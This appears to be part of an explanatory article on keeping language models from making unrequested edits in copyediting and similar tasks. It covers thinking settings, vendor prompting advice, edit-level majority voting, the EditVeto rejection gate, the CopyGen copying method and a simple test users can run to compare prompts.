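For a light copyedit, it makes sense to start with thinking off, or as low as it will go, and raise it if the model misses errors. This is an inference from two results. Thinking made models worse at following rules that a single slip can break, but it had no consistent effect on how much unnecessary code they changed when fixing bugs. Thinking is more likely to be worth keeping for a difficult translation or a summary that has to balance facts against length.

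Many leading models no longer let users turn thinking off. According to Anthropic, thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI lists "none" as a reasoning setting for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Users of models without that option can only lower the effort setting. Asking for less thinking in the prompt may not work either. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, Fable 5.2 still thought when instructed to answer directly.

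Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that the model can deliberate more than a routine task needs at higher effort settings, which is a reason to lower the effort on simple jobs. It also supplies a prompt to prevent "unrequested tidying or refactoring". This fits the idea that extra reasoning produces extra changes, but it is a company's observation, without published numbers.

Repeating the rules after the reasoning helped two of the three models in one experiment. That method requires inserting text into the model's output, and recent Claude models no longer let developers write the beginning of a reply.

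### What the companies recommend

Guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree that prompts should be clear and that newer models need fewer instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the desired outcome and warns that instructions written for older models can "add noise". Anthropic says skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* suggests starting with a simple prompt, and Tom's Guide's *You're prompting Gemini 3 wrong according to Google's new user guide* quotes Google's advice to keep prompts concise.

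The evidence on drift only partly supports shortening prompts. Shortening a prompt should reduce drift when the deleted text encouraged changes. But adding an instruction to preserve the original, which makes the prompt longer, reduced over-editing in every model that fixed the planted bugs.

Advice to "be specific" can also lead to instructions that either expand a task or limit it. One example in Anthropic's guide improves a request for a data dashboard by adding "Go beyond the basics", which would be a bad instruction for a copyedit. For users who find that Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 does too much, the guide suggests adding "Only make changes that are directly requested or clearly necessary."

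Other recommendations fit the evidence to varying degrees:

- **Examples.** Google recommends always including them, and they improved grammar correction and most models' simplifications. But small models sometimes copied content from examples into a translation.
- **Positive wording.** Both Google and Anthropic advise showing or telling a model what to do instead of what to avoid. For close editing there is little reason to follow this strictly, since "keep as much of the original code as possible" and an outright ban on synonyms both came with fewer unwanted edits.
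- **Self-checks.** Anthropic suggests ending a prompt with a request to verify the answer against stated criteria, except with Claude Opus 5, which already checks its own work. For a copyedit, the criteria should name what to compare, such as numbers, negations and words like "most".
- **Position.** Anthropic and Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* both recommend putting the instructions after a long document. This is easy to try, but neither company gives figures for its effect on faithfulness.

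### Voting on edits

The remaining methods don't depend on the model following the prompt. In edit-level majority voting, the model corrects the same text several times, and a program keeps only the edits that recur. The idea is that a model will usually fix a real grammatical error the same way each time, while its stylistic changes will vary.

Suppose a model corrects the clinic's report five times. All five versions contain "patients" and "were", but they differ elsewhere:

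| Edit | Versions containing it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| "patient" to "patients" | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| "was" to "were" | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| "do" to "does" | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| "trial" to "results" | 4, 5 | 2 |
| "pain" to "discomfort" | 2, 5 | 2 |
| "tested" to "trialled" | 3 | 1 |

If the threshold is three votes, the program applies the first three edits to the source and produces the minimal edit. If the threshold is four, it loses a real correction and leaves "the trial do not prove". If it is two, the program accepts "discomfort" and combines two incompatible fixes into "the results does not prove", which appears in none of the five versions.

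Goto and colleagues used eight versions and separate development data to choose the threshold for each collection of texts. The table compares the vote with the model's single most probable output. CWEB-G, a collection of web text, needs the fewest corrections and JFLEG the most.

| Texts | Model | Precision, single | Precision, vote | Recall, single | Recall, vote | F0.5, single | F0.5, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
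| CWEB-G | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 37.9 | 61.5 | 33.1 | 22.9 | 36.9 |
| CWEB-G | Qwen3-8B | 36.0 | 42.0 | 53.5 | 46.8 | 38.5 | 42.9 |
| BEA-2019 | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3 | 66.9 | 61.6 | 51.5 | 54.0 | 63.1 |
| BEA-2019 | Qwen3-8B | 54.8 | 73.8 | 62.9 | 53.7 | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| JFLEG | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 67.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| JFLEG | Qwen3-8B | 76.7 | 73.6 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 |

Voting helped most where few corrections were needed. On CWEB-G, both models did best when all eight votes were required, which is stricter than a majority. Some of Llama's gain probably came from removing irrelevant text that it had added after the corrected sentence.

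Voting also made the wording of the prompt matter less. Across ten prompts for Gemma 2 9B, it raised the average F0.5 on BEA-2019 from 43.9 to 50.7 and reduced the standard deviation from 2.6 to 1.2.

The main drawback of voting is that it misses corrections. On German texts, which needed almost three word changes per sentence, it lowered the scores of all three models tested, by as much as 6.8 points for Qwen3-8B. Voting also requires several outputs for every text, although the benefit leveled off at about four outputs for BEA-2019 and eight for CWEB-G.

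A vote can't remove an error that the model makes every time. If all five versions had changed "pain" to "discomfort", the edit would have passed at any threshold. Voting is also unlikely to work for a full restyling, because each version would word the sentences differently and few edits would recur.

### Rewriting first and rejecting edits afterward

A second approach lets the model rewrite freely and then decides which of its changes to keep. Fonseca Cacho (2026), in *Rewrite, Then Veto*, developed a gate of this kind for text from scanned historical documents. The method, called EditVeto, has three steps:

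1. A language model rewrites the whole passage to repair scanning errors.
2. A program aligns the rewrite with the scanned text, character by character, and groups neighboring differences into separate edits.
3. A second, much smaller model reads each proposed edit and the 60 characters on either side of it. It estimates the probability that the edit helps. The program restores the scanned text wherever the probability falls below about 0.5.

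If the clinic's report were a scan, a good gate would accept a change from "purnp" to "pump" and reject one from "pain" to "discomfort". The output can contain only text from the scan or the rewrite. The small model was trained on about 130,000 edits, each labeled by whether applying it alone would bring the passage closer to a correct transcription.

Having a model rewrite a whole passage can work better than having it replace only the errors. Fonseca Cacho tested both with Qwen3-8B. When the model was given the exact location of every error and replaced only those, the share of wrong characters rose from 2.75% to 5.62%, partly because the model often repeated text that came after the error. A full rewrite reduced the share from the original 2.75% to 2.47%, and undoing every edit that didn't touch a real error reduced it further, to 2.29%. Seeing the whole passage apparently helped the model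 write better corrections, even though it also made needless ones.

The trained gate improved the output of all five models in the main test. With Qwen2.5-72B, the share of wrong characters fell from 1.49% to 1.06%, compared with 2.26% in the uncorrected scans. The preference score (the share of passages improved minus the share made worse) rose from 0.61 to 0.84. One version of the gate needs only the two texts, so it also works on the output of a model whose internals are hidden.

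The gate helped less when the rewriting model already made few wrong edits. It raised the error rate of the winning system in the HIPE-OCRepair competition from 0.50% to 0.65%. The gate had learned from less accurate models, and when most of a system's edits are right, most of the edits the gate rejects are right too. The gate also raised the error rate on French newspapers for four of the five models.

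A gate can't add a correction that the rewrite missed, and training one requires many texts with known corrections. The scoring ignored capital letters and punctuation, so the results don't show whether the gate protects them. This particular gate may not work on modern reports. A person can apply the same principle by comparing the two versions in a word processor and rejecting unwanted changes one at a time, which is practical for a short text.

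### Controlling how a model copies

Neither voting nor gating improves the model's own copying. When a contract clause or a password has to appear exactly as it does in the source, Zhang and colleagues control the copying as the model writes. Their method, CopyGen, adds small trained components to a model without changing the model itself:

1. It checks whether the last few tokens the model wrote also appear together in the source. If the match is long enough, one component decides whether to start copying.
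2. A second component estimates how many of the source's next tokens to copy.
3. For each proposed token, the method subtracts the model's score for the best alternative from its score for the source token. A third component adjusts the difference up or down, based on the model's internal state.
4. The method copies tokens until the adjusted difference is no longer positive. If it rejects the first one, the model writes a single token in a more ordinary way and the process starts again.

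The adjustment matters because in most copying errors, the correct token scores only slightly lower than the wrong one. In one example, a model copying a long random key wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv". The difference in scores was small enough that the adjustment ranked the correct token first.

The share of passages reproduced exactly rose from 51.9% to 70.3% on average across three models and four tasks. The models also generated text about 15 times as fast because they could accept many tokens at once. Contract clauses remained difficult, with exact reproduction rising from 13.7% to only 23.6%.

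Ordinary training on the same tasks helped more, raising the average to 91.3% without CopyGen. Adding CopyGen brought it to 95.2%. CopyGen may need examples of the kind of text it will copy. For Qwen3-8B, it roughly doubled exact matches on contracts when the training data included contracts, but brought no improvement when the data contained only scientific articles and code.

CopyGen needs the model's internal states and the scores for its next token, so a person using a commercial chatbot can't add it. In the tests, the model had to reproduce specified passages without correcting them. To change "do" to "does" in a copyedit, the model would have to stop copying, write the correction, and then resume. A method that favors the source too strongly could preserve the error.

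### A test that users can run

Because results differ so much between models, a user who edits the same kind of text regularly should compare prompts on that text. A small test needs about 30 short sources, a few of which should contain no errors:

1. Before running anything, mark the corrections that each source needs.
2. Give the model each source twice, in separate conversations, once with the short prompt and once with the long one. Keep the model and its thinking setting the same.
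3. Compare each output with its source, using a word processor's comparison tool.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which output sort the changes into requested corrections, harmless extra changes, and extra changes that alter the meaning.
5. Count the missed corrections too. A model that returns every text untouched would make no unrequested changes.

Comparison tools may show a completely rewritten sentence as one change, so it helps to count the changed words as well. Changes in meaning should be counted separately.

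The result applies to each prompt as a whole. To check whether length alone has an effect, the user can also test a padded version of the short prompt. Repeating the whole test a few times would show how much the counts vary by chance.

Even a test that finds no changes in meaning leaves some risk. A model that alters the meaning of one text in ten has about a 4% chance of altering none in a sample of 30 (0.9³⁰ = 0.042). For reports where one reversed claim would be serious, the user still needs to compare every output with its source.
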